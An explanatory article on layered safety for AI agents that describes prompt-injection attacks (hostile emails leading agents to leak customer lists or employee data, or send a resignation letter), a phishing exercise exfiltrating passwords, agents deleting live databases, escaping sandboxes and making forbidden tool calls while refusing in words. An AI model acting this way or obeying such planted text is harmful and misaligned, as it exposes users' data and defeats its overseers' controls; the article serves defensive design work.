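# Layered safety for AI agents: why content filters are not enough when models take actions

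## What changes when a model can act

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again. Around 2024, most people still used AI models only as chatbots, which answer questions in text. The same kind of model now runs commands, edits files, sends messages, moves money and changes records, often with nobody watching each step. The Frontier Model Forum notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no settled definition, and defines it simply as a system that uses external tools to carry out tasks for a user.

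Layered safety means putting several safeguards, or layers, between a user's request and its effect on the world, because any one of them will sometimes fail. Chatbot developers could instead rely on a content filter, a classifier that scores a model's input or output text for forbidden kinds of content. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives as a typical example Llama Guard, a small open model that screens inputs and outputs against a list of hazard categories.

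### The agent loop

Suppose a company sets up a customer support assistant that can read the support inbox, look up customer records, issue refunds and send email. An employee starts it and tells it to deal with new mail. The first message is from a customer whose card the company charged twice.

What follows is a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the steps carry over to the support assistant:

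1. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts together a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the employee's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces output. The output may be a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out. Here it is a request to open the newest email.
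3. The harness carries out the tool call and fetches the email.
4. The harness adds the email to the end of the prompt, so that it becomes part of the model's context, the text from which the model works.
5. The model runs again on the longer prompt. Its next tool call might look up the customer's orders, and later ones might issue the refund and send a reply. The harness carries out each call and adds the result to the context as before.
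6. The model produces a message with no tool call in it, such as "I refunded the duplicate charge", and control returns to the employee.

Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that the model only emits requests, and the harness executes them. Other software can therefore inspect or refuse each action before it happens, which is why the Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural control point.

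An agent's safety depends on more than its harness. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment, which includes the files, websites and systems the agent can reach. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that a well-trained model can still be exploited if the harness is badly configured or a tool is too permissive.

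Once the harness has fetched the email, the loop also puts the company's instructions, the employee's request and a stranger's text in one prompt, though a security engineer would rather keep them apart. Codex attaches a role to each item, and the roles carry different weight. But *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) notes that current language models do not rigorously separate instructions from untrusted material inside a prompt. Long tasks make this worse because an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Each pass through the loop is another chance for the model to misread something or be hijacked, and early errors feed into later steps.

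A chatbot given the same complaint would draft a reply and perhaps recommend a refund. An employee would then read the draft, check the amount and issue the refund, so a wrong figure would do no harm until someone acted on it. The agent's refund goes out when the harness runs the call. The employee may read only the closing message, after the refund has gone out. Even a careful reader of the text could miss the problem because, as *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues, the harm in an action depends on whether the agent had the authority to take it, and the output does not contain that information.

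The damage an agent can do depends on its access, and engineers call the most damage it could do with that access its blast radius. If the support assistant could only read the inbox and report to the employee, the worst it could do is write a misleading summary. With its full set of tools, it can give away money and expose the data of every customer on file. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that failure could do. By Anthropic's account, better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the potential damage keeps growing as models become more capable and people grant them more access. A year before the paper was written, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but such access was routine by the time of writing.

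### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a permission system for the company's coding agent, distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager action is one that the agent takes to help with the task but that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a password it happened to find or deleting something that was in its way. A case from April 2026 seems to be of this kind. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Cursor, a coding agent, deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* quotes the agent's explanation that it had acted on its own to fix a credential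 mismatch when it should have asked first. This explanation is plausible, although a model's account of its own behaviour after the event is weak evidence of what led to it. The deleted data included customers' bookings, and the founder later said that the company had its data back.

In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. Fortune (2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when a small setup error on a new laptop caused the automation to mix up real systems and duplicates. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course material. Support staff at AWS, the cloud provider, helped him restore it. Díaz and colleagues imagine a much more ordinary mistake, in which a user says "email Mike about the project update" and the agent picks the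 wrong Mike.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, file or email, to make it do something its user did not ask for. The attacker only needs a way to get text to the agent, such as emailing a support assistant at the support address, and doesn't need a password or access to the company's systems.

Anthropic calls a model misaligned when it pursues a goal of its own. In its auto mode post, the company wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, although it tests every model for it. According to its website, Anthropic has also published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. These incidents alone do not show that a model had goals of its own, since overeagerness or a mistake about boundaries could also lead to such access, but they make it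 harder to treat misalignment as merely theoretical.

Anthropic's later post on containment adds user misuse to these four causes, covering both malice and carelessness. An employee might tell the support assistant to refund purchases that the employee's friends never made. Another might paste in a command without understanding it. Giving a model tools seems to make deliberate misuse easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots.

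Anthropic observes that blocking the action defends against all four of the causes it identifies. That is true just before the action happens, which is a good reason to put a check there. But the causes leave different traces. A prompt injection leaves hostile text in the context, where a scanner might find it. Overeager behaviour leaves no such text, and its steps look like reasonable problem-solving. In deliberate misuse, the action matches the user's request exactly, so a check that only compares the two will find nothing wrong.

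Developers also cannot count on better models to remove the problem. Anthropic finds that stronger models make fewer mistakes, such as misreading a situation, but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. To finish a task, its own models have escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent's code can reach.

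### Two cases for the support assistant

In case A, an unknown sender emails the assistant an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The harness fetches the email and adds it to the context, as it did with the complaint about the double charge. If the model treats the text as an instruction, it calls one tool to look up all the customers. The harness returns the list, and the model calls another tool to email it out. The assistant needs both tools every day. These calls are wrong because they retrieve every customer, send the list to an outside address and follow a stranger's request.

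In case B, there is no attacker. An employee says "clear out the old tickets", meaning complaints that the staff settled long ago. The assistant searches for records that nobody has changed for a year and is about to delete all of them, including some the company still needs. If the assistant thinks those records are no longer needed, this is an honest mistake. If the employee only wanted the tickets out of the way and the assistant chose on its own to delete them permanently, it is an overeager action. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Anthropic describes a similar case from its own incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

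A limit on outgoing email could stop case A but not case B. A backup would repair most of the damage in case B, but it would not help in case A once someone else has the customer list.

### Defence in depth

Security engineers call the use of several layers defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the use of multiple independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others remain in place to prevent harm. The idea came from the military. *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces it from the trench systems of the First World War to the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and then to civilian nuclear power.

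*Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) uses a ship's engines to explain why the word "independent" is important in the definition. Four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to all fail together than a single engine is to fail, however much work goes into the single one, and engines of different types are safer still. But four engines that burn fuel from the same contaminated tank may all stop at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack defeats several layers together. An agent has the same weakness if the model that does the work and the model that checks it are both misled by the same email.

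Safety layers for agents come in two broad types. A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary software enforces, such as a fifty-dollar cap on refunds, and it gives the same answer whatever text the model has read. A probabilistic control depends on a model's judgement, so it has an error rate. Díaz and colleagues argue for using both. Fixed rules take little account of context, so they tend either to leave gaps or to block useful work (a fifty-dollar cap also stops a legitimate refund of sixty). A model can weigh the context, but an attacker can use that context to manipulate it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar position and recommends that each control cover the ways the others fail.

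Several rates describe how well a layer works. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the deletion in case B would count towards it if the check allowed the call. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, such as a refund the customer was owed. A stricter check usually lowers the first rate and raises the second. Researchers also report the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. If a tester sent the assistant 200 versions of the email in case A and ten of them made it leak the customer list, the rate would be 5%.

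The content filter is the safeguard that agents inherited from chatbots, and its limits are the reason for the rest. Beyond it, the layers are:

1. the model's training, which can make it more resistant to planted instructions and more inclined to hold back when its authority is unclear;
2. automated checks on what the agent reads and does, among them the action classifier, a model that judges a proposed tool call before it runs and allows or blocks it;
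3. technical limits, which include sandboxes, permissions and egress controls, the last being limits on where data may go from the agent's environment;
4. separation of data from instructions, so that untrusted text cannot choose the action;
5. human approval before an action runs;
6. monitoring and recovery, which means watching the agent at work, stopping it and undoing what it has done.

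## Why filtering text is not enough

### How a content filter works

A content filter scores a piece of text, such as a user's message or a model's reply, in categories like violence, self-harm and fraud. The developer sets a threshold for each category, and the software blocks any text that scores above it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write fake invoices, and the filter scores the request at 0.91 for fraud and close to zero for everything else. If the fraud threshold is 0.8, the software blocks the request before it reaches the model. A threshold of 0.5 would catch more disguised requests, but it would also block more questions from accountants who want to know how invoice fraud works.

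Meta released Llama Guard, an early filter built on a language model, in 2023 and has since released newer versions. *AgentTrust* describes the whole family as general-purpose content moderators that do not account for actions.

Filters suit chatbots because a chatbot produces only text, and the software can hold back each reply until the filter has scored it. Filters are still useful for agents, which also write to people. For example, a filter can stop the support assistant from insulting a customer. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* includes content filters among the safeguards for agents, to catch harmful output that the model's training did not prevent. Díaz and colleagues add that small classifiers can find signs of an attack that simpler filters miss, which makes attacks harder and more expensive.

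### The harm is in the effect

Suppose the support assistant makes a tool call to delete record 4417. The call does no harm in a test copy of the database, but in the live database it may erase the only record of a customer's complaint. The text of the call can be identical in both cases, so no score based on that text alone can distinguish the two cases.

*AgentTrust* makes a similar point about "rm -rf /", a command that tells a computer to delete everything on it. Llama Guard's verdict on the command depends on the surrounding text, when it should depend on the deletion being irreversible. Someone can also store "rm" under another name and use that name in the command. The computer still deletes everything, but the command no longer contains the phrase that a simple filter looks for.

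An agent's messages to its user are a poor guide to its actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The researchers gave the models simulated tools from six fields, such as finance and law, and asked for data that the models should not have accessed. Many of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers then counted the runs in which the model made a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final message.

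They found 219 such runs out of about 4,500 even when the standing instructions told the model to check that each call was authorised. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79%. The figure for Claude was 7%. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but included the real ones, such as social security numbers, in its tool calls, so a filter that read only the reply would have missed them.

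The researchers scored only the last message, so in some of the 219 runs the model may have opened a file, realised what was in it and then declined to go on. They think this is unlikely in the three-quarters of cases with exactly one forbidden call, because the model made the call and stopped. But a model that looked once and then decided not to continue would leave the same record. That is still unauthorised access, though it is less worrying than a model that refuses in words and sends the data anyway.

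Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat and tool use more directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matching versions, with and without tools, and gave them to five open models. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary version with tools. Command R 7B had the lowest rate because it rarely used tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. Safety reminders in the standing instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

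Part of the explanation seems to be that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented some of the unsafe tool calls, mostly because the model then made no call. All five models are much less capable than the best current models, so the rates may not apply to those. Even so, the experiment shows that a model's good record of refusing unsafe requests in chat is weak evidence that it will refuse to act on them when it has tools.

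### Who authorised the action

Whether a request is an attack can depend on who sends it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other government agencies, describes an imaginary agent that installs software updates on a company's computers. For this job, it has permission to write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group that is allowed to delete logs. The same request might be routine from an administrator. Telling the two apart requires knowing the company's access rules, which are not in the text of the request.

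Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act for them. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work, which delays discovery.

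Even a check that accounts for who gave an instruction can fail. Anthropic describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked the employee to run it. The prompt looked like ordinary setup instructions for Claude Code, but it included a step to read the file holding the employee's cloud passwords, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the passwords 24 times. The instruction came from the real user, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

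### Instructions that arrive through tools

A chatbot developer can place one filter on what the user writes and another on what the model writes. An agent also reads emails, web pages and files from strangers, which reach the model as tool results. The developer can scan those too, but the text of an attack may not fall into any hazard category. The email in case A, which asks for the customer list, contains no violence or abuse. Approving the tool does not solve this either. Anthropic points out that a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can pass every malware check and still load a document containing an attack into the model's context.

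OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used in an attack on ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a restructuring meeting, with a list of tasks such as finalising job descriptions. It also claims that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles, and tells the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

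OpenAI uses the example to argue against relying on "AI firewalling", in which a classifier between the agent and the outside world sorts incoming text into malicious and ordinary. It reports that these classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. To recognise the restructuring email as an attack, a classifier would need information about whether the meeting took place and whether the company has such a compliance system. OpenAI gives no detection rates, so this is a judgement from experience. It is convincing for attacks that read like normal office mail, but cruder attacks, which tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, should be much easier to catch.

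OpenAI compares an agent to a human support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to the worker, for instance by claiming a refund never arrived, and others may make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some lies to succeed, so the software also caps the refunds the worker can give and flags emails that look like phishing. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the same job would face, and to build those.

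The comparison with a human worker is useful but slightly understates the problem. A human worker deals with perhaps a few dozen customers a day and may become suspicious when a third customer tells the same story. An agent might handle thousands of messages, and an attacker who finds a lie that works can send it repeatedly. The system would therefore need a cap on the day's total refunds as well as on each refund.

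OpenAI also uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In case A, the source is the inbox and the sink is the tool that sends email. Even if the hostile email gets past every filter, a limit on that tool can still stop the leak. OpenAI states that most attacks it knows of fail because the model's training leads it to refuse, and that in the remaining cases its Safe Url mechanism looks for private data that is about to be sent out.

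Many agents keep a memory between tasks, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that an injected instruction can stay in that memory and reappear later. A filter that scans only new messages would miss the instruction when it reappears.

### Harmless steps and irreversible ones

Some harmful sequences of actions consist entirely of steps that are acceptable on their own. *AgentTrust* gives the example of an agent that reads a settings file, re-encodes the contents and sends the result to a web address. Programmers routinely do each of these things, but if the file holds passwords, the three steps together leak them. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an earlier study in which attacks made up of individually harmless tool calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

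Looking at the sequence of actions helps, but it may not be enough to tell whether the agent is doing harm. Díaz and colleagues note that an agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be delivering a summary the user wanted or stealing the document for someone else. A fixed rule about those two steps will either block the summary or permit the theft.

Agents can also cause harm that they cannot reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an August 2026 case in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed, by making changes in the booking system that the user had not approved. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Filtering the assistant's messages would not have helped that customer, because they had no part in the conversation.

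Reviewing the log later may not reveal the harm. According to Anthropic, when a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each action has a probability p of going wrong in a way that matters. The chance that one action goes well is 1 − p. If the actions are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

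1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over ten actions, 9.5% over a hundred and 63% over a thousand. To keep that chance at 1% over a thousand actions, the chance of failure per action would have to be about one in 100,000.

The same formula shows the basic reason for using layers. If one action in a hundred is dangerous and a check misses 10% of the dangerous ones, then p = 1% × 10% = 0.1%, and a thousand actions carry the 63% risk just mentioned. Adding a second check that also misses 10% lowers p to 0.01% and the risk over a thousand actions to 9.5%, provided the two checks' mistakes are unrelated, which is a large assumption.

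The formula also assumes that actions are independent, which is only approximately true. Anthropic reports that prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. The formula predicts 9.5% for 100 independent attempts. The reported rate is probably lower because risk is uneven. If a few test situations are vulnerable and most are robust, repeated attempts keep succeeding in the same few situations. The opposite can happen in a long task, where an early misreading makes later actions riskier. The formula is useful for showing how quickly a small rate becomes a large one, but it will not give a precise forecast for a real agent.

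### Could a filter judge actions instead?

Developers can extend the filter to actions by adding a check in the harness that runs before each tool call, in time to stop irreversible harm. The check can keep a history of calls and detect a suspicious sequence. It can also use facts from outside the text, such as whether a database is live.

*AgentTrust* is an attempt to build such a check. Before a tool call runs, the software undoes common ways of disguising commands and compares the call with 170 rules. It also compares recent calls with seven known attack sequences, and it can pass unclear cases to a language model. It then allows the call, allows it with a warning, blocks it or sends it for review. On 300 test cases that came with the system, it reached the right verdict 95% of the time, usually within a few milliseconds. It scored 96.7% on another 630 cases, but the developer had patched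 the rules before that run, so this score does not measure performance on unseen attacks. Both scores also combine false positives with false negatives, and the false negative rate matters most for safety.

The extension improves on scoring text because the software can consider what a command does and what came before it. But when there are many dangerous calls, even a miss rate of a few per cent lets some through, and Anthropic reports that the action classifier in Claude Code misses about 17% of overeager actions.

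Judging authority is a harder problem. In the phishing exercise, the real user had pasted in the instruction to send the passwords, so a classifier could not have detected that someone had tricked the user, even with more computation. It would have needed a fact from outside the conversation or a rule that passwords never leave the machine, whoever asks. The support assistant has the same problem when a customer lies about a missing refund. A better classifier will not reveal the lie if the payment records do not show whether the refund was paid.

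Cartagena and Teixeira measured the effect of adding a fixed limit. In some runs, ordinary software blocked forbidden tool calls and masked personal data in tool results. The models tried forbidden calls about as often as they did without the software, though the experiment was too small to detect a modest change. But the share of runs in which personal data appeared in the reply fell by between 6 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

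Fixed limits also have gaps. *AgentTrust* describes a sandboxed agent that leaks a customer database through a network connection it is allowed to use. The sandbox works as intended, and only a check that considers what the data is could stop the leak. The objection is right that developers should check actions, but such a check needs other layers around it.

### How companies divide the layers

Companies agree that agents need several layers, but they divide them differently. The table compares four schemes.

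| Source | Layers | Where the most weight falls | Where classifiers belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Model, safety system, application, positioning | Application | Safety system |
| Díaz and colleagues (Google) | Fixed rules outside the model, defences that use a model's reasoning | Both, with fixed rules to limit the worst outcomes | Defences that use a model's reasoning |
| Anthropic | Environment, model, external content | Environment | Model |
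| Frontier Model Forum | Model, system controls, harness, tools | No ranking, but a warning against relying on detection alone | System controls |

Microsoft calls the application layer decisive because it is the only one that the builders of an agent fully control. Most organisations connect a ready-made model to their own tools and data, then decide which actions the agent may take, what it can reach and when a person must step in. Two companies with the same model and tools can therefore end up with very different security. Microsoft advises against an "everything agent" with many tools and loosely defined duties, and recommends that agents start with no permissions. The support company might therefore use one agent to read mail and draft replies, and another with access to refunds. The positioning layer, which has no counterpart in the other three schemes, covers the information users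 get about what the agent can and cannot do.

Google's fixed rules run in what Díaz and colleagues call a policy engine, software outside the model that intercepts each action. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. It could also require the user's approval before an agent emails outsiders just after reading something from a suspicious source. The researchers admit that it is difficult to write good rules for a large number of possible actions. They still consider defences based on a model's judgement inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions, because those defences can fail unpredictably.

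Anthropic advises developers to contain the agent's environment first and steer the model's behaviour second. It bases this advice on two incidents in which data left by a permitted route and there was nothing unusual for the safeguards around the model to detect. One was the phishing exercise, and in the other, a gap in the network controls let the data through because it was going to an approved address. The second incident supports Anthropic's view that safeguards at the model layer are not enough on their own, but it also shows that a hard limit protects only against what its designers anticipated.

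The schemes are more alike than they look in the table. Microsoft writes for companies that build on other people's models, so it makes sense that it stresses the application. Anthropic makes both the model and the products, so it can change either. Microsoft's idea of the application includes some of what Anthropic calls the environment, such as which files an agent can open. All four schemes put limits outside the model and treat classifiers as helpful but fallible.

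This agreement is weaker evidence than four separate findings would be. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum with OpenAI in 2023, and the Forum's paper draws on discussions with security experts inside the Forum. None of the four documents reports an experiment comparing one scheme with another. They rely on incidents and on the general argument that a model's judgement is sometimes wrong.

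### Who controls each layer

Nobody controls all the layers. The company that runs the support assistant cannot retrain the model, and the developer that trained the model does not know how large a refund should be. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work among five groups:

- Developers train the model. They can make it more resistant to prompt injection and anticipate how others are likely to use it.
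- Deployers, who offer the agent to users, can run it in a sandbox, give it as little access as possible, check its inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs.
- Tool and harness providers supply parts that developers and deployers build into their systems.
- Third parties, such as shops and websites that an agent visits, may be able to detect what the agent has authority to do.
- Users decide what to use the agent for and how much access to grant.

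The Forum wants guidance to address each group about the layers it can change. This is sensible, because making a group responsible for a layer it cannot change achieves little. For example, a user cannot repair a badly configured harness.

Problems often arise where one group relies on another. Anthropic notes that a remote tool's behaviour can change after a company has approved it, so the company's trust may no longer be justified. Relying on users to approve commands is also risky, because office workers usually cannot judge whether a command is safe, though programmers often can. Anthropic therefore argues that products for people without this technical knowledge need stronger isolation, with always-on limits set by an administrator. A deployer who leaves these decisions to such users has in practice removed a layer of protection, even if the product still shows an approval button.

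Microsoft also insists on separate identities for agents. If the support assistant works under an employee's account, the company cannot tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent issued a refund. It also cannot withdraw the agent's access without locking out the employee.

### What governments ask for

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from five countries released the guidance that includes the firewall example (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate led the work, and the other agencies were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is not binding.

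The broadest and strictest recommendation from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies also suggest first considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. On a plain reading, the support assistant with its full set of tools falls outside the limit to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, because it handles both money and personal data.

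For the agents that organisations do use, the agencies ask for several overlapping layers, with controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including at tool calls. They recommend filters for prompt injection but expect input controls to "partially mitigate" the risks. Several of their other recommendations go further than a filter could:

- Each agent should have its own identity and only the access its task requires.
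- Software should check permission at every request, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges.
- System designers or operators, and never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies give network transfers and the deletion of critical records as examples.
- Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.
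- Organisations should widen an agent's access in stages, and be ready to reduce it again after failures.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why they want a check at every request. A company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. It adds a scheduling tool from another supplier without a proper review, and the system checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over the scheduling tool, and the agent keeps running with its old permissions. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can reach the ones that handle billing and refunds. No single message in this attack needs to contain anything a content filter would block.

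Much as the Frontier Model Forum does, the agencies address their advice on designing agents mainly to developers, and their advice on deploying and operating agents to vendors and the organisations that use them. But the two documents differ greatly in ambition. The Forum discusses how to secure agents that carry out long and complex tasks, while the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

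Later statements gave similar advice. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cyber security, but advised them to introduce agents cautiously, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and access. In August, Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was calling for sandboxes, oversight and tight access controls.

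Organisations already give agents higher-risk tasks, although the six-agency guidance advises keeping to low-risk ones. An Anthropic article that refers readers to this guidance also describes as routine a level of access that would let Claude take down an internal service. The agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The advice offers little protection to organisations that have chosen to use agents for higher-risk work, so they depend much more on how well the individual layers work.

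## Training the model to resist and hold back

The innermost layer is the model's own training. A model first learns to predict text, and then the developer rewards some kinds of behaviour and discourages others. For an agent, developers use these later stages to teach the model to refuse harmful tasks, rank instructions by their source, treat tool results as information rather than instructions, and stay within what the user authorised. Progress on one of these does not guarantee progress on the others. At least one recent model set a record for resisting attackers but was poor at respecting limits.

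### Refusing harmful tasks

In refusal training, the developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining. The developer also mixes in harmless requests that look similar, so that the model does not learn to decline everything. Developers publish the results in system cards, which are documents about their tests of a new model.

It is hard to make a model refuse more malicious requests without also making it refuse more harmless ones. In tests of cyber tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards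 it adds to its products. A developer can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

A model's standing instructions also affect how it handles harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled these requests better on claude.ai, where the prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API that other companies build on, which doesn't add them. The company that runs the support assistant would have to write its own.

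Refusal training does little to protect the support assistant in case A or case B, because the employee's request is harmless in both. To resist the email in case A, the model has to follow instructions only from sources with the authority to give them.

### Ranking instructions by source

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that the model learns to apply when instructions conflict. OpenAI's version puts the model developer's rules first, then the instructions of the company that built the agent, then the user's request, and finally tool results. If the support company forbids refunds above fifty dollars and an employee asks for one of sixty, the model should follow the company. If an email tells the assistant to send out the customer list, the model should carry on with the employee's task, because an email has no authority to give it a new one.

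OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict, rewarding it for following the higher-ranked source. On OpenAI's internal test of conflicts between the agent's builder and its user, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.95. It rose from 0.84 to 0.95 for conflicts between OpenAI's rules and the user, but stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between OpenAI's rules and the builder. The model did as well as before on a set of hard science questions. Its chat answers seem to have become slightly worse, beating those of an older model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

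A model that scores 0.95 still gets roughly one conflict in twenty wrong. These errors occur because the prompt mixes instructions with untrusted text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that hostile text can imitate trusted text despite the labels, or draw the model's attention away from the company's instructions. The model has learned to respect the ranking, but no other software enforces it.

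An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source, regardless of intent. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would still have sent the passwords unless the company had given it a higher-ranked rule against doing so.

### Treating tool results as data

Training the model never to follow instructions in a tool result would prevent it from doing some legitimate tasks. Suppose the employee tells the support assistant to handle refunds "according to the policy in the shared folder". The policy reaches the model as a tool result. The assistant has to follow the refund rules, because the employee pointed to them, but ignore a line that someone has slipped into the same document asking for the customer list.

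Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. They found that existing tests mostly leave them out and use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely. A defence can score well on those tests by making the agent ignore much of what it reads, since the agent needs none of it. The researchers built a benchmark, AgentPI, with five kinds of context-dependent task and matching attacks, and ran eight defences on it. None combined strong security with high usefulness and low delay.

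The eight defences ranged from text filters to monitors that watch actions, so the result does not show how well training in particular works. It does affect how to interpret a low attack success rate, because an agent that has learned to distrust every document will resist nearly all injections but also fail to apply the refund policy. Developers should therefore also report how often the agent follows a document's instructions when the user has asked it to.

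### One round of adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model, finding the attacks that work and training the model to resist them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process for the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which the model can click and type on the user's behalf. People used to do most of the attacking in such exercises. OpenAI built an automated attacker, which is itself a language model:

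1. The attacker works towards a harmful outcome, such as getting the browser agent to send an email or make a bank transfer.
2. It drafts an injection, for example a hostile email, and submits the draft to a simulator.
3. The simulator works out what the browser agent would do if it came across that email, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the record to revise its draft and tries again. It repeats this several times before it commits to a final version.
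5. Reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, makes the attacker better with each success and failure.
6. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. The aim is for the agent to ignore the planted instructions and continue with the user's task.
7. OpenAI releases the new version to users. It also uses the records to improve other safeguards, such as monitoring, and the search for attacks continues.

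In one attack the system found, a hostile email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. This lets it see why an attempt failed. If the agent became suspicious of the sender's address, for instance, the attacker can change the address and keep the rest of the attack. OpenAI found that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also discovered strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

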